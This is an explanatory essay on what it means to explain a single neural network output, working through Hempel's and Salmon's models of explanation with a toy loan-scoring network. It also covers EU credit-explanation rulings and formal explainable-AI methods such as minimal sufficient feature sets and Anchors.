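# What it would mean to explain a single output of a neural network

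## A single output and what can be asked about it

A neural network is a computer program that turns an input into an output by doing arithmetic with a large set of stored numbers. A training procedure adjusts those numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples closely enough. Banks use such networks to score loan applications, and chatbots use them to produce text one word or part of a word at a time. When a bank rejects an applicant because of a score, or a chatbot prints an odd word, people ask why. Computer scientists have built many methods for answering that question, under the names "explainable AI" and "interpretability". Philosophers of science had already argued for decades about what an explanation is. Räz (2024), in *From Explanations to Interpretability and Back*, traces that debate to Carl Hempel's work of 1948 and finds that no theory has won general agreement since.

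Explaining a single output means answering a question about why one run of a network produced that output from its input. There are several such questions, and telling them apart takes some knowledge of what happens during the run.

### From input to output

The stored numbers are the network's parameters, which consist of weights and biases (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2026). The network does its arithmetic in layers of small units. Each unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds the products and its bias together, and applies a simple function to the total. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z).

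The results of one layer are the inputs of the next, until the last layer returns the output. Engineers call this trip from input to output a forward pass. The lecture notes *Neural Networks* (2026) write it as functions nested inside one another,

$$\hat{y} = f^{[L]}(f^{[L-1]}(\cdots f^{[1]}(x)\cdots)),$$

where x is the input, ŷ the output and L the number of layers. Chance plays no part in this arithmetic. The same parameters and the same input give the same output every time.

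Imagine a bank whose network is small enough to work by hand. It takes three facts about an applicant, each either 0 or 1: income A (1 if high), savings B (1 if the applicant has them) and postcode C (1 for a prosperous district). Two units sit between input and output:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(A + B), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(A + B - 1), \qquad \text{score} = h_1 - h_2.$$

The bank approves the loan if the score is above 0.5. One applicant has A = B = C = 1. Then h1 is 2, h2 is 1, the score is 1, and the bank approves.

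An applicant with neither income nor savings scores 0. An applicant with just one of them has h1 = 1 and h2 = 0, and so scores 1. An applicant with both has h1 = 2, but h2 reduces the score to 1. The score is therefore 1 for anyone with income or savings and 0 for everyone else. Postcode has a weight of zero in both units, so changing it has no effect. The network has eleven parameters, including those set to zero: three weights and a bias for each of the two units, and two weights and a bias for the score.

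In the example, half of the applicants have a high income, half have savings, and the two are independent. Postcode matches income (C = A) for 90% of applicants, so someone could guess an applicant's income fairly well from the postcode alone, even though the network doesn't use the postcode.

### From scores to a drawn token

A language model is a network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or a piece of one. In Jurafsky and Martin's example, an imagined model is given "So long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the".

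The last layer does not produce probabilities directly. It produces one raw score per token, called a logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities by raising e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

For example, a vocabulary might have only three tokens, with scores 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to each score gives 7.389, 2.718 and 1, which add up to 11.107. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Each extra point of score multiplies a token's probability, relative to the other tokens, by 2.718.

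A further step has to use these three numbers to pick a token. The software could always take the most likely one, which is called greedy decoding. *Large Language Models*, a chapter from an earlier draft of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook, advises against this because it produces generic text that often repeats itself. The usual practice is sampling, in which the software draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities. One way to do this is to lay the probabilities end to end on a line from 0 to 1 and generate a random number. The first token covers the stretch from 0 to 0.665, the second the stretch from there to 0.910, and the third the rest. Suppose the random number on this run is 0.93. The software then picks the third token, which had a 9% chance, adds it to the text, and runs the network again to get the next token.

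Most systems also have a setting called temperature, and the software divides the scores by it before applying softmax. The figures above assume a temperature of 1. At 0.5, the scores become 4, 2 and 0, the probabilities become 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016, and the same draw of 0.93 picks the second token. So the token on the screen depends on the text, the parameters, the temperature and a random number, and the last two are not part of the network.

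### What exactly is to be explained

Philosophers call the thing to be explained the explanandum and whatever explains it the explanans. *Studies in the Logic of Explanation* (Hempel and Oppenheim, 1948) defines an explanandum as a sentence describing a phenomenon, not the phenomenon itself, and an explanans as a set of sentences put forward to account for the phenomenon.

Hempel (1965) points out in *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* that a request to "explain the aurora borealis" has no clear meaning until somebody says which fact about the aurora is puzzling. It might be that the aurora appears mostly at high northern latitudes, or that its brightest years coincide with peaks in sunspots. Each fact fits a question of the form "why is it the case that p?", and each question needs its own answer.

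"Explain this output" has the same defect. The two examples yield at least these sentences:

| What somebody may be asking | Loan example | Token example |
|---|---|---|
| Why this score, or this distribution? | The score is 1. | The probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. |
| Why this token? | (The bank draws nothing at random.) | The third token came out. |
| Why this rather than that? | The bank approved the loan rather than refusing it. | The third token came out rather than the first. |
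| Why is the network built to respond in this way? | Anyone with income or savings scores 1. | After this text, the first token gets the highest score. |
| Is the answer correct? | The applicant will repay. | The third token is the right word here. |

When people talk about chatbots, "the output" can mean the distribution or the token. The text and the parameters completely determine the distribution, including the third token's probability of 0.090. Philosophers of chance disagree about whether fully explaining that probability also explains why the third token was sampled instead of one seven times as likely. This question doesn't arise in the loan example, because a score of 1 is above 0.5 on every run.

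Räz distinguishes the open question "why did this person get this prediction?" from more specific ones, such as why the person got a 0 rather than a 1, or which inputs close to the person's own would have produced a 1. The open question covers, in principle, the whole history behind the prediction, while a "rather than" question is narrower. Räz also includes two questions that do not begin with "why": which input did the network receive, and which predictor did the bank use? Both ask for facts that help determine the output. An applicant whose file wrongly records no savings may only want to know what the file contained.

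We can also ask why the network is built as it is, which means asking where its parameters came from. In the other questions, we take the parameters as given. The philosopher of science Ernest Nagel sorted answers to why-questions into four patterns: deductive, probabilistic, functional and genetic (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024, *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens*). The last two fit here. A genetic answer would be an account of how training on past loans left a weight of zero on postcode. A functional answer would be that the second unit is there to stop an applicant with both income and savings from scoring 2.

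The table could include more questions. *GFGE* (2026), a proposal for unifying the methods of explainable AI, lists requests for a reason, a contrast, a hypothetical outcome, a feasible change and a global pattern. A refused applicant often wants the feasible change most. Other questions are about the world beyond the network. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) separates explaining how a model works from using the model to explain what it predicts. One question of the second kind is why people with savings repay their debts, which the loan network's arithmetic does not help to answer.

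To clear up the confusion, Räz proposes a notation that records, for any proposed explanation, which part of the machine-learning set-up does the explaining and which part is explained. Most existing methods turn out to explain an output in terms of the trained model and leave out the training procedure. Boge and Mosig report that some critics deny that these methods produce explanations at all, because a picture with its important pixels highlighted is nothing like a claim or a proposition. The critics have a modest point under Hempel and Oppenheim's definition, but a person can usually turn such a picture into sentences that are true or false.

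### One output and the whole model

Mattioli and colleagues describe a standard division in explainable AI between local methods, which aim to explain a single prediction, and global methods, which aim to explain the whole model. The global description of the loan network is short: the network gives every applicant with income or savings a score of 1, and every other applicant a score of 0. Räz points out that a full description of what a model returns for every input also tells us how any particular output would change if the input changed.

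Full descriptions are rare, however, and most so-called global explanations are summaries, such as the average importance of each input. An average implies little about any one case. Across all applicants to the imaginary bank, income and savings matter equally, but for an applicant with a high income and no savings, the output is due entirely to income. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (Górski, 2026), a study of credit scoring, gives a similar example in which a model may put half its weight on income overall, while credit history decides a particular case.

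European courts have had to choose between requiring disclosure of the aggregate weights, which apply across all cases, and the reasons for an individual result. Górski reports that an appeal court in Amsterdam required only the aggregate weights. Austria's Federal Administrative Court took a similar line, but an Advocate General of the EU's highest court wanted both in a dispute over the German credit agency SCHUFA.

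### Explaining and justifying

The last row of the table is a different kind of question from the others. Someone who asks "why?" may want to know what caused something, or may want grounds for believing a claim. Hempel called the second kind of question reason-seeking. For example, someone who hears that a hurricane will veer out into the Atlantic and replies "why should this be so?" wants evidence for the forecast, since the hurricane has not veered yet and there is nothing to explain.

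Hempel thought the two sorts of question were connected, because a good explanation of why p is the case also gives grounds for believing p. This holds for the loan. The arithmetic gives excellent grounds for believing that the score is 1, but none for believing that the applicant will repay. The explanation of the score would still be correct if the applicant defaulted next year.

In law, "justification" means more than evidence. *The Case Against Explainability* (2023) treats an explanation as identifying the main factors that led to a decision, and a justification as also showing that the decision was right and just. Suppose the bank's network gave weight to postcode after all. Its arithmetic would explain each score as well as before, but the bank would find its decisions much harder to defend. The EU's 2023 consumer credit directive requires lenders to assess creditworthiness using relevant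 and accurate information about the consumer's income, expenses and other financial circumstances, and it is doubtful that living in a prosperous neighbourhood counts.

Górski argues that borrowers mostly need justification, and compares the lender with a judge. People expect a judgment to give the facts of the case, the applicable rules and an argument connecting them, not a report of which neurons fired in the judge's head. Beisbart and Räz (2022), in *Philosophy of science at sea*, also lean towards justification as the purpose of a legal "right to explanation". But they add, rightly it seems, that a lender cannot state the reasons behind a decision without some explanation of how the decision came about, since a justification that cites income and savings is worthless if the network's output in fact depended on postcode.

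Terminology varies. Yao (2021), in *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI*, uses "explanation" for both tasks and calls an account that justifies the use of a model in its social setting a "role-explanation". The label matters little as long as nobody offers one kind of account when the other is wanted.

### Why the parameters do not settle it

The owner of a network can read every parameter and record every step of a forward pass. No one has had such access to a human brain. Even so, a complete record may not explain the output, and people can still disagree about what does.

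The usual reply is that there are too many parameters. The language model Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion, and Jurafsky and Martin put the largest models at many trillions. Reading Llama's at one per second would take almost 13,000 years. Räz concludes that citing everything that led to an output, including the model, the training data and the training process, explains nothing, because nobody could take it in. The parameters are also unlabelled, and Beisbart and Räz note that even researchers who know them all cannot easily match the activity of the units to anything recognisable in the data.

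Some philosophers dispute this conclusion. Adrian Erasmus and colleagues argued in 2020 that the outputs of neural networks already have explanations by the usual philosophical standards, and that these explanations are merely hard to understand. Beisbart and Räz reply that computer scientists would be unlikely to work so hard on explainability if they already had it. That is weak evidence, since we would expect the same effort from people who have an explanation they cannot understand. The underlying question is whether an account that no one can understand counts as an explanation.

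In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer's credit insufficient. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled in February 2025 that the customer was entitled to an explanation. Handing over the algorithm would not be enough, according to the CJEU's press release on the judgment, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), because an algorithm is neither concise nor intelligible enough. The court suggested that a company might instead show how far different personal data would have changed the result. *Explaining Credit Scores*, a commentary on the ruling, notes that even a detailed step-by-step account of the procedure falls short. Górski takes the same view of source code and weights under the credit directive. Member states have had to apply the directive's rules since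 20 November 2026, the date Regulation Tomorrow (2023) reported when the text appeared.

Explaining an output can be difficult even when the network is small and easy to read. The loan network has only eleven parameters, all visible, and for this applicant the forward pass reduces to 2 − 1 = 1. The score is still 1 if the income is removed, or if the savings are removed instead. Two people can agree on all these numbers and still disagree about whether the applicant got the loan because of the income, the savings, or both, since the parameters don't specify which facts belong in the explanation.

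## Deriving the output from laws, or showing that it was likely: Hempel, 1948 to 1965

Hempel proposed a logical test for which facts belong in an explanation. They are the facts from which, given some general laws, we can deduce that the event happened. Hempel and Oppenheim use the example of a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The column first drops a little and then rises fast. The heat reaches the glass before the mercury, so the tube expands and leaves the mercury more room. Then the mercury warms up, and it expands more than glass does. The particular facts in this explanation are that there is a glass tube partly full of mercury and that it is in hot water. The general ones are the laws of how glass and mercury expand and the fact that glass conducts heat poorly. Together they imply the drop and then the rise.

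### Deducing an approval

Hempel and Oppenheim set four conditions for a sound explanation. The explanandum must follow logically from the explanans. The explanans must contain general laws, and the deduction must fail without them. Observation or experiment must be able, at least in principle, to test the explanans. Finally, every sentence in the explanans must be true. Hempel later named an argument of this sort a deductive-nomological (DN) explanation, from the Greek *nomos*, "law". Its form is

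$$\frac{C_1, \ldots, C_k \qquad L_1, \ldots, L_r}{E}$$

where the C's describe particular facts, the L's are laws and E is the explanandum.

The loan approval fits this form easily:

- L1: Whenever the bank's network receives the values A, B and C, it returns ReLU(A + B) − ReLU(A + B − 1).
- L2: Whenever the network returns a score above 0.5, the bank approves the loan.
- C1: In this applicant's file, A = B = C = 1.
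- E: The bank approved this applicant's loan.

Putting the values from C1 into L1 gives 2 − 1 = 1, which is above 0.5, so L2 implies that the loan is approved. Without the laws, the file implies nothing about the loan. L1 describes how this machine combines income and savings, which is a fact about the world rather than a truth of arithmetic. Anyone with access to the network can test L1 by giving the network a file and checking the score.

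In the token example, the probabilities follow in the same way from the three scores and the rule that the software applies softmax at a temperature of 1. If we add the random number, 0.93, and the rule for using it to pick a token, it also follows that the software picks the third token.

Hempel and Oppenheim held that explanation and prediction have the same logical form and differ only in whether we already know that the event happened when we give the argument. On this view, a neural network's output is very easy to explain, because the forward pass is itself the calculation that the DN argument needs. The bank's software has therefore already done most of the work of explaining an output when it computes it.

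Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, accept this result for networks of any size. Their example is a system that grades the density of breast tissue, a risk factor for cancer, in mammograms. It uses ResNet-18, an 18-layer image network, trained on 41,479 mammograms. In hospital use, its choice among four grades matched the experts' 90% of the time. Erasmus and colleagues would explain why the system gave an image a particular grade by deducing that grade from every weight and connection, the numbers that encode the image, and the rule that the output is the most probable grade.

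Their list of premises also includes the output value, which must be removed because no law is needed to deduce an output that is already among the premises. Hempel gives the example of starting from the premise that some soap bubbles first expanded and then receded, and inferring that they first expanded. The inference is valid but explains nothing. The argument about the mammogram works just as well without the output value as a premise.

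Erasmus and colleagues infer from such examples what they call the indefeasibility thesis, which says that adding complexity to an explanation does not make the phenomenon any less explainable. If a conclusion follows from a law and some facts, it still follows when we replace the law with a thousand smaller laws that together imply that law. The argument is harder to understand, but it is still a deduction from laws.

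Erasmus and colleagues are right that a deduction does not weaken as its premises multiply. It is less clear that a deduction with very many premises still explains in Hempel's sense. Hempel thought that a DN argument helps us understand an event by showing that it was to be expected. ResNet-18 has more than eleven million parameters, and nobody can work through them and come to expect a particular grade, so people can only run the network and see what it returns.

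Everyday explanations have the opposite problem, because they leave out the laws. A clerk might tell the applicant, "You got the loan because of your income." In 1962 the philosopher Michael Scriven pointed out that a knee hitting a desk can explain why an inkwell tipped over, although nobody could state a law about knees and inkwells. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* recounts, Hempel replied that the speaker implies such a law without stating it. There is a law to support the clerk's remark, since the network approves everyone with a high income. No such law would support "You got the loan because of your postcode," since the network refuses people in prosperous districts who have neither income nor savings. But it is hard to see how a law that the applicant has never heard of could help them understand anything, and the encyclopedia raises the same objection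 to Hempel's reply.

### Whether a trained network contains laws

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez argues against Erasmus and colleagues that networks have no DN explanations. One of Páez's objections is that a description of a trained model is a finite list of particular facts (this weight is 1, that bias is −1, and so on). Hempel insisted that a law must be general, and that a sentence equivalent to such a list does not qualify.

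A list of weights is not a law, but L1 is more than that, because it applies to every applicant. Although only eight different files are possible, there is no limit on the number of applicants. L1 also passes Hempel's test, taken from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, of whether a generalisation supports claims about what would have happened. The law that gases expand when heated at constant pressure supports the claim that the oxygen in a certain cylinder would have expanded if heated that way. Hempel contrasts this with the statement that all members of the Greenbury School Board for 1964 are bald. Even if true, that statement gives no reason to think that someone else would have been bald as a member. L1 resembles the law about gases, because it implies that this applicant would still have scored 1 without savings.

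Páez adds that a trained model has a narrow scope, serves a single purpose and often uses features that match no natural category. Hempel and Oppenheim had already accepted narrow laws. They count a true generalisation about how bodies fall on the moon as a law, though a "derivative" one, because it follows from more fundamental laws. They say the same of the statement that all sixteen ice cubes in a particular refrigerator are colder than 10 degrees. L1 is plausibly a derivative law too, because it follows from the physics of computer chips and facts about how the bank's machine is built and programmed, although nobody would write out the derivation.

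Hempel admitted that he could not fully define a law, and philosophers still have no agreed definition, so someone could still deny that L1 is a law. The same dispute exists in biology over Mendel's law of segregation, which has exceptions. Some philosophers conclude that such generalisations explain things without being laws. On that view, L1 can still explain the approval, but we have to give up Hempel's requirement that an explanation include a law.

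Páez's other main objection is that nobody can verify the parameters, so nobody can tell whether a proposed explanation is true. Different settings of the parameters can produce the same outputs. In the loan network, for example, if we swapped the two hidden units along with their weights, every applicant would get the same score, so we could not tell from the outputs alone which version the bank uses.

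But the bank can read the parameters from the file instead of working them out from the outputs, and so can anyone else when a developer publishes the weights, as Meta does for Llama 3.1. The objection fails in those cases. It has some force for customers of a company that keeps its weights secret, because they have to take any explanation on trust, but the explanation may well be true even so. Hempel and Oppenheim deliberately required the premises to be true, not merely supported by the evidence, because if an account later proved false, we would say it had never been an explanation.

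Páez also doubts that deterministic laws can link a network's inputs to its outputs, since no class of inputs leads to the correct decision every time. But such laws don't require the outputs to be correct. If the network always gives a certain mammogram the same wrong grade, we can deduce that grade just as we could deduce a correct one.

### Deductions that explain nothing

A more serious problem for Hempel is that some arguments meet all his conditions and still fail to explain. In the best-known example, we deduce the length of a flagpole's shadow from the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, and this seems to explain the shadow's length. We can deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow in the same way, but the shadow does not explain why the pole is that tall.

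We can reverse the loan example in the same way. Suppose the bank refuses a different applicant, whose score was 0. According to L1, only applicants with neither income nor savings score 0, so this applicant has neither. The premises are true and testable, and the deduction needs the law. A neighbour who saw the refusal letter could use this argument to learn about the applicant's finances, but nobody would say that the refusal explains why the applicant has neither income nor savings.

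Hempel's account also allows explanations that cite irrelevant facts. In an example from Henry Kyburg, a witch touches some table salt with a wand, and the salt then dissolves in water. All salt "hexed" in this way dissolves in water, so we can deduce that this sample would dissolve, but the hex had nothing to do with it. Similarly, the loan network approves everyone who has savings and lives in a prosperous district, so we can deduce that our applicant, who meets both conditions, gets the loan. The argument is sound, but the district had nothing to do with the decision, because the network gives the postcode a weight of zero.

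Erasmus and colleagues reply that an explanation with irrelevant premises is worse but is still an explanation. They add that replacing the law that all salt dissolves with the claim that all and only hexed salt dissolves would make the explanation fail, because that claim is false. But Kyburg's example doesn't need the word "only". "All hexed salt dissolves" is true and can serve as the sole law in the argument, so their reply doesn't resolve the original difficulty.

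They also say that the complexity of accurate networks is not irrelevant in the way a hex is, but this is doubtful. For an applicant with a high income and no savings, the second hidden unit outputs 0. The weight from that unit to the score is −1, but any other number would give the same score. Large ReLU networks typically have many units that output zero on any one run, and a full derivation lists every weight leading out of them.

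### High probability in place of certainty

Many scientific laws are statistical, so they do not let us deduce what will happen in a single case. To cover them, Hempel added a second kind of explanation in the 1960s. In his example, John Jones recovers quickly from a streptococcus infection. Jones took penicillin, and the probability of recovery for people who take it is close to 1. These facts do not guarantee the recovery, but they make it very likely. Hempel called this an inductive-statistical (IS) explanation and wrote it as

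$$\frac{p(G, F) = r \qquad F_i}{G_i}\;[r]$$

The top line states that the probability of G among cases of F is r, and that case i is an F. The r in brackets shows how strongly these premises support the conclusion that i is also a G. Hempel required r to be "fairly close to 1", but thought any exact minimum, such as 0.8, would be arbitrary.

The loan example gives an argument of this form. Nine in ten applicants from prosperous districts have a high income, and all of those get the loan. The rest get it only if they have savings. Half of applicants have savings, wherever they live. The bank therefore approves 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 95% of applicants from prosperous districts. Our applicant comes from such a district, so approval was very likely. This argument provides good grounds for expecting the approval but does not explain it, because the network ignores postcodes.

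Hempel noticed a different problem, which is that two statistical arguments with true premises can support opposite conclusions. Jones might have had a strain of streptococcus that resists penicillin, and people with that strain seldom recover quickly. One argument would then make his quick recovery nearly certain, and another would make it very unlikely. *Hempel's Ambiguity* (Coffa, 1974) imagines Jones as a Texan philosopher in a world where most Texans are millionaires and most philosophers are not. We would have an explanation whether or not he turned out to be rich. DN arguments cannot conflict like this, because true premises never imply both a sentence and its opposite.

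Hempel's solution was the requirement of maximal specificity. If the premises and everything else we know put the case in a narrower class within F, they must also imply the probability of G in that class, and that probability must equal r. The requirement makes an exception for probabilities that are trivially true. For example, after the approval we know that our applicant belongs to the class of approved applicants, all of whom got the loan by definition. Without the exception, this kind of knowledge would rule out every IS explanation. The requirement also lets us leave out details that don't affect the probability, such as the temperature when we explain how much of a radon sample has decayed.

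Imagine another applicant, who lives in a prosperous district and has savings but not a high income. The probability of approval changes as we learn more:

| What we know about the applicant | Share of such applicants approved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75% |
| Prosperous district | 95% |
| Prosperous district, no high income | 50% |
| Prosperous district, no high income, savings | 100% |

Someone who knows only the postcode has an argument that meets Hempel's requirement. Once they also learn the income, the argument no longer meets it, and the best replacement gives a probability of only 50%. This is awkward for the indefeasibility thesis. Erasmus and colleagues acknowledge that new facts can lower the probability, and say the result is a less successful explanation. By Hempel's standard it is no longer an explanation, because the probability is not high.

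Maximal specificity turns an IS explanation of a deterministic network's output into a DN explanation, as the last row of the table shows. As we learn more about the input, the class narrows until it contains only runs with exactly this input. Those runs all give the same output, so its probability is 1 and the statistical law becomes universal. We can sometimes stop sooner, for example once we know that this applicant has savings, but in a network nobody has analysed, the exact input is the only class we can be sure is narrow enough.

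Wesley Salmon, Hempel's most persistent critic on statistical explanation, thought that this was true of IS explanations in general. Salmon (1974), in *Comments on 'Hempel's Ambiguity' by J. Alberto Coffa*, builds on Coffa's argument that a being who knew all the relevant facts could never give an IS explanation, because it would always have a deduction instead. On this view, an IS explanation is only a DN explanation with some premises missing, which people use because they do not know the rest. Salmon objected that Hempel had tacitly assumed determinism, which Salmon thought false of radioactive atoms. A forward pass is deterministic, whether or not atoms are. The bank has the network and the file, so it can deduce its own scores and has no use for an IS explanation of them.

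For an outsider who knows the approval rates but nothing about an applicant beyond the postcode, however, the 95% argument meets the requirements of high probability and maximal specificity. A defender of Hempel could reply that the 95% figure isn't a law, because it depends on who applies and would change if the bank started advertising to people with different incomes, even if the network stayed the same. Hempel's 1968 reappraisal, *Maximal Specificity and Lawlikeness in Probabilistic Explanation*, answers some objections in this way, by requiring the statistical generalisation to be lawlike. But Hempel wasn't able to define "lawlike", which weakens the defence. Prosperous districts have also had richer residents for a long time, and many regularities that social scientists use in explanations are no more stable.

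Erasmus and colleagues use the IS account to explain why a network is accurate, not why it gave a single output. For the mammogram system, the statistical laws would be details of the training procedure, and the particular facts would be details of the images. Páez replies that this changes the subject, since Hempel meant to explain individual events. We can know that a network is reliable without knowing how it reached a particular answer. Páez also finds it unclear how facts about training could be statistical laws. Páez is right about the change of subject. Hempel had a separate category, deductive-statistical explanation, for deriving one statistical regularity from others, and an explanation of an accuracy rate seems to belong there. It could help us judge whether an output is likely to be correct, but it would not explain why a particular image got its grade.

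### The fewest facts that fix an output

Maximal specificity tells us to include every fact that matters, but not to leave out the facts that do not. Computer scientists have developed a definition that does this. Take a classifier f, an input x and a set S of input features. The set is sufficient if

$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every possible input } x' \text{ that agrees with } x \text{ on } S.$$

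In other words, the values of the features in S fix the output, whatever values the other features have. A sufficient set is minimal if removing any feature would make it insufficient. Researchers call a minimal sufficient set an abductive explanation. *FAME* (2026), a paper on computing such sets for large networks, takes the term from 2019 work by Ignatiev and colleagues. The field is called "formal explainable AI".

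For the applicant with A = B = C = 1, a high income is sufficient on its own, because everyone with a high income scores 1, and savings are sufficient for the same reason. Postcode is not sufficient, because someone in a prosperous district with neither a high income nor savings scores 0. The minimal sets are therefore {A} and {B}. For an applicant with neither a high income nor savings, the only minimal set is {A, B}, because the bank would approve if either value changed.

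Each minimal set gives us a short DN explanation. "The network approves everyone with a high income, and this applicant has a high income" is a valid argument that uses a law. It avoids the hexed salt counterexample because a minimal set contains no irrelevant features, and the flagpole counterexample because the definition always runs from inputs to outputs, so the explanation can't be reversed. We still have to choose between income and savings. Both arguments are equally good by Hempel's standards, and you can't tell from either one that the other exists.

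A common way to find a minimal set is to start with all the features and try removing them one at a time, letting each removed feature vary. A feature stays in the set if removing it could change the output. For our applicant, trying postcode, then income, then savings leaves {B}, while trying postcode, then savings, then income leaves {A}. The explanation the applicant gets therefore depends on the order in which the software tries the features.

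A person can check all eight inputs when there are three yes-or-no features, but 100 features free to vary give 2<sup>100</sup> inputs, or about 10<sup>30</sup>. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (2020) proves that checking whether a given set of features is sufficient is coNP-complete for networks with several layers. A single counterexample proves that a set is not sufficient, and one forward pass confirms the counterexample. There may be no short proof that a set is sufficient, however, and nobody knows a method that is fast for every network.

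Deciding whether there is a sufficient set of at most k features is thought to be harder still. The problem is Σ₂ᵖ-complete, which reflects the need to search through many sets and do a hard check on each. For a single unit, both tasks are easy, because we can rank the features by how much they contribute and test whether the top k are enough. For decision trees, which people often recommend because they are easy to read, checking a set is easy, but finding the smallest one is NP-complete, so no fast general method is known. This difficulty is one reason researchers usually settle for a minimal set, which may be larger than the smallest but takes only one check per feature to find.

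When the input is an image, they often also relax the definition by considering only slight changes to the remaining pixels. The resulting narrow law is that every image that matches this one in certain pixels, and nearly matches it in the rest, gets the same label. With this weaker guarantee, *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (2025) explains outputs of networks with hundreds of thousands of neurons. Its algorithm is up to ten times faster than earlier ones on small networks. On the large ones, it can find hundreds of counterfactuals, which are altered images that change the output and so prove that certain pixels must stay in the set of fixed pixels. But developers had trained these large networks so that small changes to an image would provably not alter the label. The method also covers only feedforward networks with ReLU units. Extending it to other architectures, such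 as those of language models, will require better ways to verify what such networks do.

*FAME* uses a technique called abstract interpretation, which calculates limits on what each unit could output instead of trying inputs one by one. In the loan network, suppose income is fixed at 1 and savings can take any value from 0 to 1. The first unit's output then lies between 1 and 2, and the second unit's between 0 and 1. The score is always 1, but subtracting these ranges without tracking how the two units move together gives a range of 0 to 2. This calculation can't rule out a refusal, so savings have to stay in the set. The result is {A, B}, which is sufficient but larger than necessary. More careful calculations reduce this problem but don't eliminate it, and *FAME* includes a way to measure how far its sets could be from truly minimal ones. It provides the first explanations of this approximate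 kind for a ResNet, the type of network in the mammogram system, on a standard collection of small photographs called CIFAR-10. A network of that size is too large for exact methods.

Another approach reads laws directly from the network's structure. A ReLU unit is either on, passing its total along, or off, returning zero. As long as no unit switches, the whole network is a linear function of its inputs. Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) use this in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks* to explain the decisions of networks that control autonomous systems. They run the network on an input, note which units are on, and write down the inequalities that keep each unit on or off. They then add the conditions under which the network chooses the same output, and remove every inequality that the others already imply. The remaining inequalities are an exact statement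 of conditions that guarantee the decision.

To apply this to the loan network, we can let income and savings take any value from 0 to 1. Both units are on for our applicant, so A + B > 0 and A + B − 1 > 0. The second inequality implies the first, and the score is 1 whenever both units are on, so the explanation reduces to A + B > 1. This is true, and it implies the approval. But it excludes people with a high income and no savings, for whom A + B is exactly 1, and the bank approves them too. The second unit switches on when A + B passes 1, but the bank's decision is the same on both sides of that boundary. An explanation can therefore describe the network exactly and still wrongly suggest that the applicant needed both income and savings.

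A network with n units can have up to 2<sup>n</sup> such regions. Woods and colleagues avoid listing them all by starting from the region that contains the input. But describing a single region of a large network may still take thousands of inequalities, each involving every feature of the input.

### Rules that hold most of the time

Guaranteeing that a set of features fixes the output can take a lot of computation, so some methods accept a high probability instead. In 2018 Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced Anchors, which looks for a simple rule that the input satisfies and under which the network nearly always gives the same output. The user sets a threshold, such as 95%. The software varies the features that the rule leaves open, runs the network on the results, and estimates how often the output stays the same. Among the rules that reach the threshold, it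 prefers the one that applies to the most inputs. Other researchers have similarly relaxed the definition of a sufficient set, requiring only that the chosen features fix the output with at least a given probability. Anchors needs only the network's outputs, so it works on networks of any size or design, even if their weights are secret.

These methods closely resemble Hempel's IS explanation and share its weakness. Suppose the software varies the open features by drawing on real applicants who fit the rule. The network then approves 95% of the samples for the rule "lives in a prosperous district", which is enough for the rule to pass. The rule also applies to half of all applicants, as many as "has a high income" does. If the software instead varies income and savings without regard to the postcode, the approval rate falls to 75% and the rule fails. The sampling method therefore determines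 whether the applicant is told about the postcode, even though the network ignores the postcode in both cases.

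## Finding the factors that change the probabilities: Salmon, 1970 to 1971

Hempel asked whether the facts in an explanation make the outcome likely. Salmon, in a 1970 essay and a 1971 book, asked instead whether each fact changes how likely the outcome is. In one of his examples, which works like the hexed salt, a man regularly takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. The pills don't explain why, because men who don't take them never become pregnant either.

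### Relevance and screening off

Salmon's account is called the statistical relevance (SR) model. A factor F is statistically relevant to an outcome E, within a class of cases K, if

$$P(E \mid K, F) \neq P(E \mid K).$$

Among men, the probability of pregnancy is zero with or without the pills, so the pills are irrelevant. Among women they are relevant.

By this definition, postcode is relevant to getting a loan from the imaginary bank, which approves 95% of applicants from prosperous districts but only 75% of all applicants. For the other districts, the same calculation gives 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 55%. Yet the network ignores postcode. Salmon dealt with such cases by comparing factors with one another:

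| Share approved | Prosperous district | Other district |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 100% | 100% |
| No high income | 50% | 50% |

Once we know the income, the postcode makes no further difference to the probability of approval. In Salmon's terms, income screens off postcode. Postcode doesn't screen off income, because within either kind of district the approval rate still depends on income. Similarly, a storm is more probable when the barometer is falling, but atmospheric pressure screens off the barometer reading.

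To explain an outcome, we divide the class of cases into cells until no further factor changes the probability within any cell. Cells with the same probability count as one. Salmon called the result a homogeneous partition. An SR explanation states the outcome's probability in the whole class, its probability in each cell of the partition, and the cell to which the case belongs. For our applicant, who has a high income, savings and a prosperous postcode, it states that:

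- the bank approves 75% of applicants;
- it approves 100% of those with a high income or savings, and 0% of those with neither;
- this applicant is in the first group.

The explanation rightly leaves out postcode. It also settles, in a way, whether the applicant got the loan because of the income or the savings. Applicants with both belong in the same cell as applicants with only one, so the relevant fact is that this applicant had at least one of them.

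We aren't meant to infer the approval from these three statements. Salmon wrote that irrelevancies are "harmless in arguments but fatal in explanations" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy). He concluded that an explanation is a collection of relevant information and need not be an argument.

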